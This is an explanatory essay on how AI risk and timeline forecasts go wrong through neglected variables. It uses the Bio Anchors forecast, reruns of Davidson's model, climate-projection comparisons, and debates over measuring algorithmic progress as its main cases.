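# Finding the neglected variables in AI risk forecasts

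## What is a neglected variable, and how can one be recognised afterwards?

AI risk forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how much harm could follow. Research groups, AI companies and individual analysts publish them, and regulators have begun to ask for them. For example, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model the large-scale risks of their systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a review of the field and a workshop with 22 experts, and found no consensus on how to estimate and model such risks.

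A forecast reduces the future to a few drivers, which are quantities whose change affects the outcome, such as computing power or the number of researchers. A neglected variable is a driver that would change the forecast's answer but that the forecast left out, held constant, or set aside with a condition such as "barring government intervention". It can make a forecast fail even when the numbers used were accurate. Better measurement can correct a wrong number, but correcting for a neglected variable requires changing the model itself.

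### How most forecasts are built

Most forecasts combine three estimates: how fast the inputs to AI will grow, how much capability those inputs will produce, and what effects that capability will have once people use it.

The input that forecasters count most often is training compute, the total computation that goes into training one model. They count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) and describe its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Developers also find better training methods, which bring the same capability within reach of less computation. Effective compute folds the two together. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines it as training compute multiplied by the factor by which better software has cut the compute needed for a given capability. So a model trained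 with 10^25 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as some reference methods, has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. With C for training compute and A for the accumulated gain from algorithms:

effective compute = A × C

log(effective compute) = log A + log C

Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its yearly growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of the growth in each. Estimates of the algorithmic part vary a good deal. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold each year.

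Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines these parts in a typical way. The user sets investment in training and the price-performance of hardware, which together determine the physical FLOP available in a given year. The model adjusts this figure for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, then compares the result with an estimate of the FLOP a transformative AI system would need. This gives a probability of transformative AI for each year.

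Other forecasters replace the fixed requirement with a curve. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, models the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform as an S-shaped curve that rises with effective compute. The steepness of the curve is an educated guess. The note's range implies that going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes an efficiency gain of between about 4.5-fold and 67-fold. Automation then speeds up research, which raises algorithmic efficiency and allows more automation. This loop takes the median simulation past 99% automation in 2032.

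Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk rather than as harm itself, because the damage also depends on who uses a system, against whom, and how well the target defends itself. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Malcolm Murray and colleagues estimate harm from capabilities by starting with the risk that attackers pose with little or no AI. Experts then judge how far a given benchmark score would raise each factor in that risk, such as the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each success does. A simulation draws repeatedly from the experts' ranges and combines the draws into a distribution for total harm. If AI help doubled the number of attacks and made each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, expected damage would triple, other things being equal.

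### Four kinds of failure

Other things are often not equal, and a forecast can mishandle them in four ways. The simplest is to include a driver in the model but give it the wrong value. For example, Bio Anchors, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, put algorithmic progress far too low, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Such an error can be very large, but critics can see the driver in the model and dispute its value. The other three failures all involve neglected variables.

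A frozen driver is a factor that the model holds constant even though it changes in the world. Jackson and colleagues find this in most current risk models, which trace a likely line of attack against an assumed state of defence. In reality, defenders adapt and attackers change tactics from month to month. In the example above, damage triples only if the defenders do nothing new.

Frozen drivers can be hard to spot, because the constant may not appear as a number. While building the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to replace its earlier model, the AI Futures Project found an assumption it had not known it was making. The earlier model treated gains in software efficiency as never becoming harder to find. If AI help doubled the speed of software research, the growth rate of software efficiency also doubled, and stayed doubled for ever.

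An absent driver is one that the model leaves out entirely. The newer model has no term for AI speeding up the design and production of chips, or for automation in the wider economy. Its builders know this and adjust their forecasts by hand. One of them moved his own median date for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes. Such an adjustment is sensible for drivers one cannot name, though its size is based on intuition.

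A measure of capability can omit a variable in the same way. Pretraining loss scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A forecast that measured capability by pretraining loss alone would therefore miss a large improvement in that later stage.

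Finally, a forecaster can exclude a driver by stating a condition. METR expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", a runaway process in which AI keeps improving AI software without needing more hardware. Such conditions are legitimate, and an event that breaks one does not refute the forecast. They cause harm when readers remember the date and forget the condition, or when the excluded event was likely enough to decide the outcome.

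In practice, these failures occur together. With every parameter at its median, the earlier model from the AI Futures Project predicted a superhuman AI coder in January 2027, and the newer one predicted it in December 2031. The group attributes about one year of the difference to revised parameters and another to slower projected growth in compute and staff. Roughly two years come from a weaker effect of automation on research, which covers the unnoticed assumption about software gains, a different way of filling in the years before full automation, and a bug. The last year comes from adding experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas, which the earlier model left out. Changes to the model's structure therefore account for more of the revision than changes to its numbers. But the breakdown only compares one forecast with another, so it doesn't show that the newer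 one is closer to the truth.

### Why sensitivity analysis does not find them

The standard check on a forecasting model is sensitivity analysis, which *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) defines as the study of how much of the uncertainty in a model's output comes from each input. The analyst gives each uncertain input a plausible range, runs the model many times with different values, and records which inputs change the output most.

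METR did this for its eight-parameter model. The two parameters that delayed automation most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly added capability turns into automated tasks. The others had modest effects. These results help in deciding what to measure next. But the note gives only one path each for compute and research staff, while most other parameters get a range. The model also has no term for feedback from the wider economy, so varying its parameters cannot show how much that feedback would matter.

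*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) points out that sensitivity analysis in general succeeds only if the analyst has identified every source of uncertainty, which is usually impossible to prove. It also cites a sharper version of this point from the geologist Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, who note that the analysis measures a parameter's sensitivity in the equation, which may differ from its sensitivity in nature.

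Their best illustration is the safety model for Yucca Mountain, a proposed store for radioactive waste in the United States, which contained 286 sub-models. For one key input, the speed at which water seeps down through the rock, the modellers allowed a range of 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found, at the depth of the store, a form of chlorine that came from atmospheric atomic bomb tests, so the water must have got there within decades. The revised estimate was around three metres a year, thousands of times higher. According to the account that Saltelli and colleagues repeat, the value was wrong because the modellers had treated the rock as uniform and left out a variable, the cracks and faults through which water runs. Varying the seepage rate between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year would not have revealed this omission.

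Forecasters often leave out the relations between inputs, which are also part of a model's content. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have forty-five, as Jackson and colleagues note, and most current risk models treat the parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues see some value in checking whether the ranking of important variables stays stable when different experts supply the inputs. A stable ranking shows that a model is coherent, but the model could still be wrong about the world.

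### How a missing driver hides in the data

One might hope that a missing driver would at least spoil a model's fit to past data. Often it does not, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that an outcome y depends on two drivers:

y = βx + γz

Here β and γ are the strengths of the two effects. The forecaster has data on x and y but has left out z. Suppose also that z has so far moved with x at a steady rate δ, so that z = δx. Substituting gives:

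y = βx + γδx = (β + γδ)x

A forecaster who fits a line to x and y will therefore estimate a slope of β + γδ, attributing the effects of both drivers to x. Statisticians call the extra term γδ omitted-variable bias. The bias does not harm predictions as long as δ stays the same. If δ changes to δ′, the prediction is off by γ(δ − δ′)x, and the forecaster could not have foreseen this from the earlier fit. Judging the bias requires outside knowledge, because the data alone cannot refute even the assumption that it is zero, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) stresses.

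Saltelli and colleagues recount an expensive mistake in finance. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that used a correlation between defaults. Analysts had estimated the correlation from a short period when the housing market was rising, so joint defaults looked very rare. The correlation depended on the state of the housing market, but the formula did not include that as a variable, so it lost its predictive power when the market turned.

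The same thing can happen with compute and algorithms. Suppose AI progress, measured in effective compute, is 1.0 order of magnitude a year, with 0.6 from training compute (about a fourfold increase) and 0.4 from algorithms (about two and a half times). A forecaster who tracks only compute concludes that each unit of compute growth produces 1.67 units of progress (1.0/0.6). In the formula, β and γ are both 1 and δ is 0.4/0.6. This estimate fits perfectly until compute growth halves.

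| Case | Growth from compute | Growth from algorithms | Actual progress | Compute-only forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the slowdown | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms keep their pace | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow by a quarter | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow in step | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

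For a milestone seven orders of magnitude away, the compute-only model gives 14 years. The true answer is 10 years if algorithmic progress keeps its pace. If algorithmic progress slows in step with compute, the 14-year forecast is right, but for a reason the model doesn't include.

Which row of the table is correct depends on which inputs drive algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the input is experiment compute. In their model, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, they forecast month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend is simply extrapolated. In an appendix, they also include human researchers as an input. If research staff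 kept growing while compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress would slow by less, as in the middle rows of the table.

The question is hard to settle from past data because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of their model by comparing AI models of different sizes within two families, and a single slope relating compute to time horizon fitted the 30 data points well. But that test holds algorithms fixed by design, so it doesn't show whether algorithmic progress would slow along with compute growth. The size of the projected delay depends on whether it would.

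### Rerunning an old forecast with the inputs that came true

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, an analyst can separate bad inputs from bad structure by rerunning the old model with the actual input values in place of the forecaster's guesses. If the new result matches what happened, the model was sound and the inputs were wrong. If a gap remains, something in the model's structure is probably wrong.

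In the case where algorithms kept their pace, the compute-only forecaster predicted 1.0 and progress came to 0.7, so the forecast looks 0.3 too high. Rerunning the model with the actual compute growth of 0.3 gives 0.5, which is 0.2 too low. The wrong input had therefore added 0.5 to the forecast, while the missing driver had taken away 0.2. Because these errors partly cancelled, the original miss understated the input error and completely hid the structural one.

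This idea is best developed in climate science. A climate projection depends on physics and on a guess about future forcing, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the planet's energy balance. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with what happened after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. It counted a projection as consistent with observation if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

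Ten of the 17 projections passed on warming over time, while four had projected too much warming and three too little. Hausfather and colleagues then corrected for forcing by dividing warming by the change in forcing, in both the projections and the observations, and comparing the ratios. This did not require rerunning the old models, many of which would be hard to revive. Fourteen of the 17 passed this second test. The best-known projection that did better on it is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of the excess came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, and the projected warming per unit of forcing agrees with the record.

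The number of passing projections rose from 10 to 14 because five went from failing to passing and one, from 1970, went from passing to failing. Several models of that period left out the slow uptake of heat by the oceans, which made them warm too much for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two omissions roughly cancelled, so the temperatures came out about right. Checking only the temperatures would not have revealed either omission. The correction did not improve the average skill score, which was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is perfect agreement.

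Dividing by forcing works only while warming responds roughly linearly to forcing, and it failed for Hansen's low-emissions scenario, in which forcing stays almost flat after 2000. The study's sample is also effectively smaller than 17 projections, because they come from 11 papers and three reports of the UN's climate panel, and two papers by Hansen and colleagues supply five of them.

Hindsight is a subtler problem, because whoever reruns the model already knows the outcome when deciding what counts as an input. The early climate models had no term for methane, so methane was an absent driver, but the correction for forcing treats its omission as an input error. An analyst who classifies such omissions differently will get a different verdict on the same forecast.

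AI forecasts also have few outcomes to be checked against. METR doubts that anyone can test its model on data from before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025 that the main effect in the model had hardly begun. Catastrophic harms have not happened, so there are no outcomes against which to rerun forecasts of them. Jackson and colleagues add that near misses are poorly documented.

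Even a clean rerun does not identify the cause of the remaining gap. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, observed that when a model's prediction fails, the fault may lie in its laws, its data or its basic conception, and there is no simple way to tell which. The leftover 0.2 in the compute-only example could equally come from better algorithms, better training data, a larger research workforce or some mixture. To choose between them, the analyst needs a period in which the candidates moved differently, such as a year in which compute slowed but hiring did not.

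## Why did the best-known compute-based forecast come out about twenty years late?

Bio Anchors, the 2020 forecast that greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, is a good one to analyze this way because its assumptions are numerical and analysts have since checked many of them against later data. The forecast, published as *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimated when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its median estimate was 2052. In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, judged the forecast about twenty years late, since current estimates mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He was comparing it with newer forecasts, so the size of the miss could still change.

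### How much compute would a transformative model need?

Nobody had built such a model, so Cotra started from the human brain and estimated how much computation it took to produce one. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP a second and takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach its peak, so one lifetime comes to 10^24 FLOP. Counting evolution as part of the training raises the estimate to 10^41 FLOP. For that figure, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, and that all ancestors together performed 10^25 FLOP a second for 10^16 seconds.

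She put most of her weight between these extremes. There she assumed that a transformative model would look like the neural networks of 2020, scaled up until it ran on about ten times the brain's computation. To get from running such a model to training it, she used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, D is the number of training examples, and H is the length of each example in seconds. Cotra calls H the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is about one word for predicting the next word, but could be years for a skill whose results take years to appear. D grows with P, the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the network, and in one worked example Cotra sets it at 1,700 × P^0.8.

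That example concerns a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour, as people can. Cotra guessed that it would need a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F at 10^11 and P at 3 × 10^9. At that size, it would need about 65 billion examples, each an hour (3,600 seconds) long, and the formula gives roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

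For a transformative model, F rises to about 10^16 and P to about 3 × 10^14. Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the neural-network estimate into three versions. She ended up with six estimates and also allowed for the possibility that all of them were too low.

| What the estimate is based on | Median training FLOP | Weight |
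| --- | --- | --- |
| One human lifetime, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (around 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Brain-like computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (around 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (around a year) | 10^38 | 15% |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
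| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is far above the raw 10^24 for two reasons. Cotra multiplied the raw figure by a thousand, partly because the models of 2020 needed far more experience than a child does. She also gave no probability to values below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019 had used about 10^23 FLOP, so if that were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

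### From compute to a date

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. Three trends then make the required compute attainable, at rates Cotra chose and Epoch AI summarizes. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run grows quickly up to 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

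Multiplying the rates for the years after 2025 gives growth in effective compute by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6 a year. Cotra projected the trends forward and compared them with the full range of compute requirements. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of the report, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

This calculation has no term for AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson added one in 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he kept the Bio Anchors method for setting the compute requirement but divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. He then estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of these tasks to automating all of them. In his model, investment also surges once AI becomes impressive enough to attract investors' attention.

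Adding self-improvement to Bio Anchors moved its median forecast about ten years earlier, to 2043, so the original forecast had left out a major driver. Alexander doubts that this omission explains the miss, because self-improvement had barely begun to have effects in early 2026 and even 2043 looked late by then.

### What the 2025 rerun changed

In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model, whose standard settings gave full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox made two changes, and it matters which one produced his result.

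He first changed the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson's settings had it growing about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's measurements pointed to about twelvefold, with physical compute growing four- to fivefold and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year. This change alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox also replaced the compute requirement, which Davidson had put at 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox based his estimate on what existing models could do. He judged that the best models of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate some 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. From Crox's starting point, that puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure. This change alone moved the date to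 2032.

With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and research staff and arrived at a mean of 2030, with 2026 as the aggressive case and 2035 as the conservative case.

The 2030 result depends on both the measured growth rates and the lower requirement, although Alexander describes it as what Davidson's model gives with Epoch's numbers. The growth rates alone move the model's date only to late 2034, and the lower requirement accounts for the remaining difference. Correcting the requirement moves the date by eight years if it is done before correcting the growth rates and by about six if it is done afterwards, so neither change has a fixed share of the error. In either order, the requirement moves the date at least as far as the growth rates do.

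Only the growth step of the rerun uses actual inputs. The 2.5% is a judgement that Crox found hard to ground in data, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% defensible. An analyst making that judgement in 2025, when many people already expect AI around 2030, can hardly avoid being influenced by that expectation. So the agreement between the rerun and current forecasts is weak evidence that the repaired model is right.

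### Was one wrong parameter enough?

Alexander gives a simpler explanation in the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, where he compares Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with Epoch's data. He finds that their estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But they left out the length of training runs. A company that runs the same chips for six months instead of three gets twice the compute, so longer runs add to growth even if spending stays flat. Their big error was putting algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year, when Epoch's figure is threefold. Overall, he writes, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and it grew 10.7-fold.

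Small differences in a yearly rate matter because the distance is so great. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's middle estimates lie near 10^35, twelve orders of magnitude higher. At a constant rate of growth g, the time needed is:

years = 12 / log10(g)

At 3.6-fold growth this comes to about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold to about 12. Counting from 2020, the dates are 2042 and 2032.

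The correction accounts for only ten of the twenty years by which Cotra's forecast was supposedly late. The problem is the slower growth rate, since growth of 3.6-fold a year doesn't produce a date in the 2050s. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, the figure Crox gives for Davidson's original settings, takes 30 years and gives a date of 2050.

The 2.5 comes from Davidson's settings, in which the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips used for training grows 55%. Together these make physical compute grow about 1.9-fold a year, and algorithms contribute another factor of 1.3. Alexander's 3.6 is harder to reconcile with these settings. He also gives 3.6 as Epoch's figure for physical compute alone, so one of the two may be a mistake. The 3.6 may also reflect the fast growth Cotra expected before 2025. The rates she chose for later years are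 close to Crox's number.

The choice between them determines how much one parameter can explain. The table shows how many years it takes to cover twelve orders of magnitude when we correct one input at a time, taking Epoch's figures as correct.

| Original growth in effective compute | No correction | Algorithms only | Physical compute only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6-fold a year | 22 | 13 | 18 | 12 |
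| 2.5-fold a year | 30 | 16 | 17 | 11 |

In the top row, Alexander is right that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. In the bottom row, correcting physical compute helps almost as much, and neither correction is enough alone. The error in physical compute may also turn out to be smaller than it looks now, because Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, and it may still do so.

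The top row also implies that the missing run length can have had only a modest effect. If algorithms account for a factor of 1.3 in the 3.6, the older models had physical compute growing about 2.8-fold a year, against Epoch's 3.6, a gap of a factor of 1.3. Run length can explain at most that gap, because Alexander says the smaller errors all pointed the same way.

Alexander attributes the failure mainly to a wrong estimate of algorithmic progress in an otherwise sound model. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study of image-recognition models by Hernandez and Brown, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought that progress on narrow, well-defined benchmarks would overstate progress towards a transformative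 model. If she had used the study's rate, the 22 years would have become 18, so most of the error came from the evidence she had. The true rate is still not settled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates a sixfold yearly gain, which gives about ten years in the same calculation.

Cotra's later revision doesn't fit the one-parameter account very well either. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040 by changing several assumptions, and none of the changes was simply an increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

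### A requirement with no date attached

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, challenged the requirement itself in a comment on the retrospective. Alexander shared the objection in *Open Thread 422*, said he hadn't heard it before, and asked whether everyone had missed it.

Cotra needed to know how far the machine learning of 2020 fell short of the brain. Her reference points were other cases where engineers compete with nature, such as dialysis machines against kidneys and solar panels against leaves, as well as the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these have little to do with the state of algorithms in 2020, so they would have led to nearly the same estimate twenty years earlier or later.

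This is a problem because the model subtracts algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards. Suppose a forecaster had made the same comparisons in 2000 and got the same requirement. By 2020, after subtracting twenty years of progress, that forecaster would have had a much lower requirement than Cotra's. The two forecasts can't both be right, and the method gives no basis for choosing between the starting years.

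At Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, twenty years of progress is a factor of about 190, or a little over two orders of magnitude. That is uncomfortable but small compared with the spread of her estimates. At threefold a year, it is nine and a half orders of magnitude, which is most of the gap the forecast has to cover. Correcting the growth rate, as Alexander proposes, therefore makes this problem much worse.

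The objection doesn't apply to everything in the report. Cotra took the ratio of computation to parameters and the formula for training data from the networks of her day. She based her cut-off at low values on what companies had and hadn't managed to build by 2020. But she set F by comparison with the brain, and an error of one order of magnitude in F becomes an error of almost two in the training requirement, because a larger model also needs more data.

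If Schneider-Joseph is right, the forecast failed because it left out a variable. The model includes the growth of algorithmic efficiency but not its starting level, and a better growth rate can't make up for that. The objection establishes only that the compute requirement was poorly tied to a date, not that it was too high. Crox's replacement figure, which is based on the performance of real models, is far lower, which suggests that the requirement was also too high.

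### Extra thinking time, and averages of doubtful estimates

Another reply to Alexander's defence concerns test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to reason before it answers. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, but progress sped up. On this account, a good part of the gain came from test-time compute, which would be another driver of progress that Bio Anchors didn't measure.

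Alexander accepts that test-time compute put a kink in the trend around 2024 and that Cotra had no parameter for it, but he thinks the kink is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. In his favour, longer reasoning costs more, and past a certain length a company would do better to hire a person. This limits how much reasoning developers can add at a given price, though a one-off gain could still bring a particular date forward by a couple of years.

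The same reply also criticizes averaging the six estimates. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that using only the medium-horizon estimate would barely change the result. Averaging helps when the estimates are measurements of one quantity with random errors, but Cotra's are rival theories of what determines the requirement, and the evolutionary one rests mostly on the nervous systems of worms. If the process that produced the theories was unsound, a reasonable-looking average is little evidence for the ones in the middle.

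Of the four kinds of failure, this criticism is closest to an absent driver, though it doesn't fit neatly. If brains and evolution don't determine the requirement, whatever does is missing from the model. Nobody can test this directly until someone trains a transformative model and counts the FLOP. Getting a plausible date from a corrected growth rate can't settle it, because too high a requirement and too fast a growth rate can cancel out and give the same date as the correct values.

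### Why early dates got so little probability

Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI range widely, from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. Even so, her model gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, according to Epoch AI's summary.

Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used single values for the rate at which compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a choice that Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised about two years later. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it reaches about 4 × 10^28 by 2030. Only the lifetime estimate has a median below that, and its weight is 5%. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute reaches 2 × 10^33, which also exceeds the short-horizon estimate's median and brings the combined weight to 25%, but falls just short of the genome estimate's median.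 Faster growth therefore makes a date around 2030 several times as probable, even with the same distribution for the requirement.

Cotra's forecast kept the weights on different horizon lengths fixed over time, though she wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely in later years. She expected researchers to find ways of training on shorter tasks, for instance by having people reward good intermediate steps, and thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Going from the medium horizon to the short one lowers the compute requirement by about three and a half orders of magnitude, which equals about six years of growth at 3.6-fold a year.

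Her judgement about what the model left out pushed the same way. She thought the model overstated the chance of early arrival, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could slow things down. She also thought it understated the chance of arrival by later dates, since researchers might by then have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Neither omission has contributed much to the forecast's error so far.

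Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast, and a spreadsheet that let readers change the inputs. Alexander suggests that if the growth rates had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. It probably would have, given a wide enough range, but it could not have identified the length of training runs or the state of algorithms in 2020, because neither was in the model.

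## Is algorithmic progress a driver or a name for what the model leaves out?

Analysts who correct Bio Anchors replace one yearly rate of algorithmic progress with another, which assumes the rate can be measured. Researchers can count a company's chips and estimate how long they ran, but they can't count ideas in a comparable way. So they take the gain in capability over some period, estimate how much of it the growth in training compute explains, and call the rest algorithmic progress.

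Economists measure technology in much the same way, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). An economist works out how much of a country's growth comes from extra labour and capital, and puts the remainder, called the Solow residual, down to productivity. For AI, suppose that a capability index K would rise in proportion to training compute C if algorithms never changed. The usual model then sets K equal to effective compute, A × C, and the algorithmic gain is whatever is left over:

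A = K / C

A includes everything that raises K without raising C. It also absorbs errors in C, and outsiders have to guess the training compute of most recent models. If they guess too high, A comes out too low. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that outsiders have typically guessed too high for Anthropic's models. A forecaster who extrapolates A assumes that a mixture of unmeasured drivers will keep growing at the same combined pace.

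### What ends up in the residual

Better training data may be the largest part of algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Much of the data gain came from better filtering of the same web pages. The two gains overlap, since upgrading both cut compute about 15-fold over the period (1.57-fold a year), whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for poor text.

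A also includes the effect of distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's review of the evidence mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, using about 3% of BERT's training compute. DistilBERT looks extremely efficient because the 3% figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work at length before answering, raise a similar problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that switching to these models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. In the formula above, this gain counts as better algorithms, although part of it comes from computation that C leaves out.

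Algorithmic progress is hard to separate even from growth in hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the chips run at only 40% of peak until engineers bring them back to 60%. If the company counts this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it counts the same improvement twice.

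The essay also tries to break down the saving in one real case. A small open project called nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold saving. The essay splits this into factors of six from cheaper hardware, five from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and eight from better data. These are guesses by a writer who claims no expertise in the subject, but they show how little of the "algorithmic" saving might come from algorithms in the narrow sense.

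### Estimates from 1.7-fold to 60-fold a year

Hernandez and Brown made the oldest and simplest of the well-known estimates. They studied one narrow task, image recognition, and looked for the least compute needed in later years to match the accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, which gives the 1.7-fold yearly rate that Cotra started from.

Anson Ho and colleagues moved to language models in 2024, using hundreds of them from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a curve for L, the error a model makes in predicting text:

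L = L₀ + c₁ / (q_N × N)^α + c₂ / (q_D × D)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the error that no model can remove. q_N and q_D are how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data, and the fit assumes that both grow exponentially with the calendar year. The estimated gain in pretraining was about threefold a year.

The fit assumes that every lab has the same algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that labs' algorithms differ and that labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If labs with better algorithms use less data, data looks less useful than it is, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the calendar year. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues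 found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap implies that Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13%.

Whitfill calls this a first pass because the studies differ in other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the size of the models in their data. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if the labs with the best algorithms also collect the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year was estimated at anywhere from 16.5% to 93%, depending on whether the correlation was 0.5 or −0.5.

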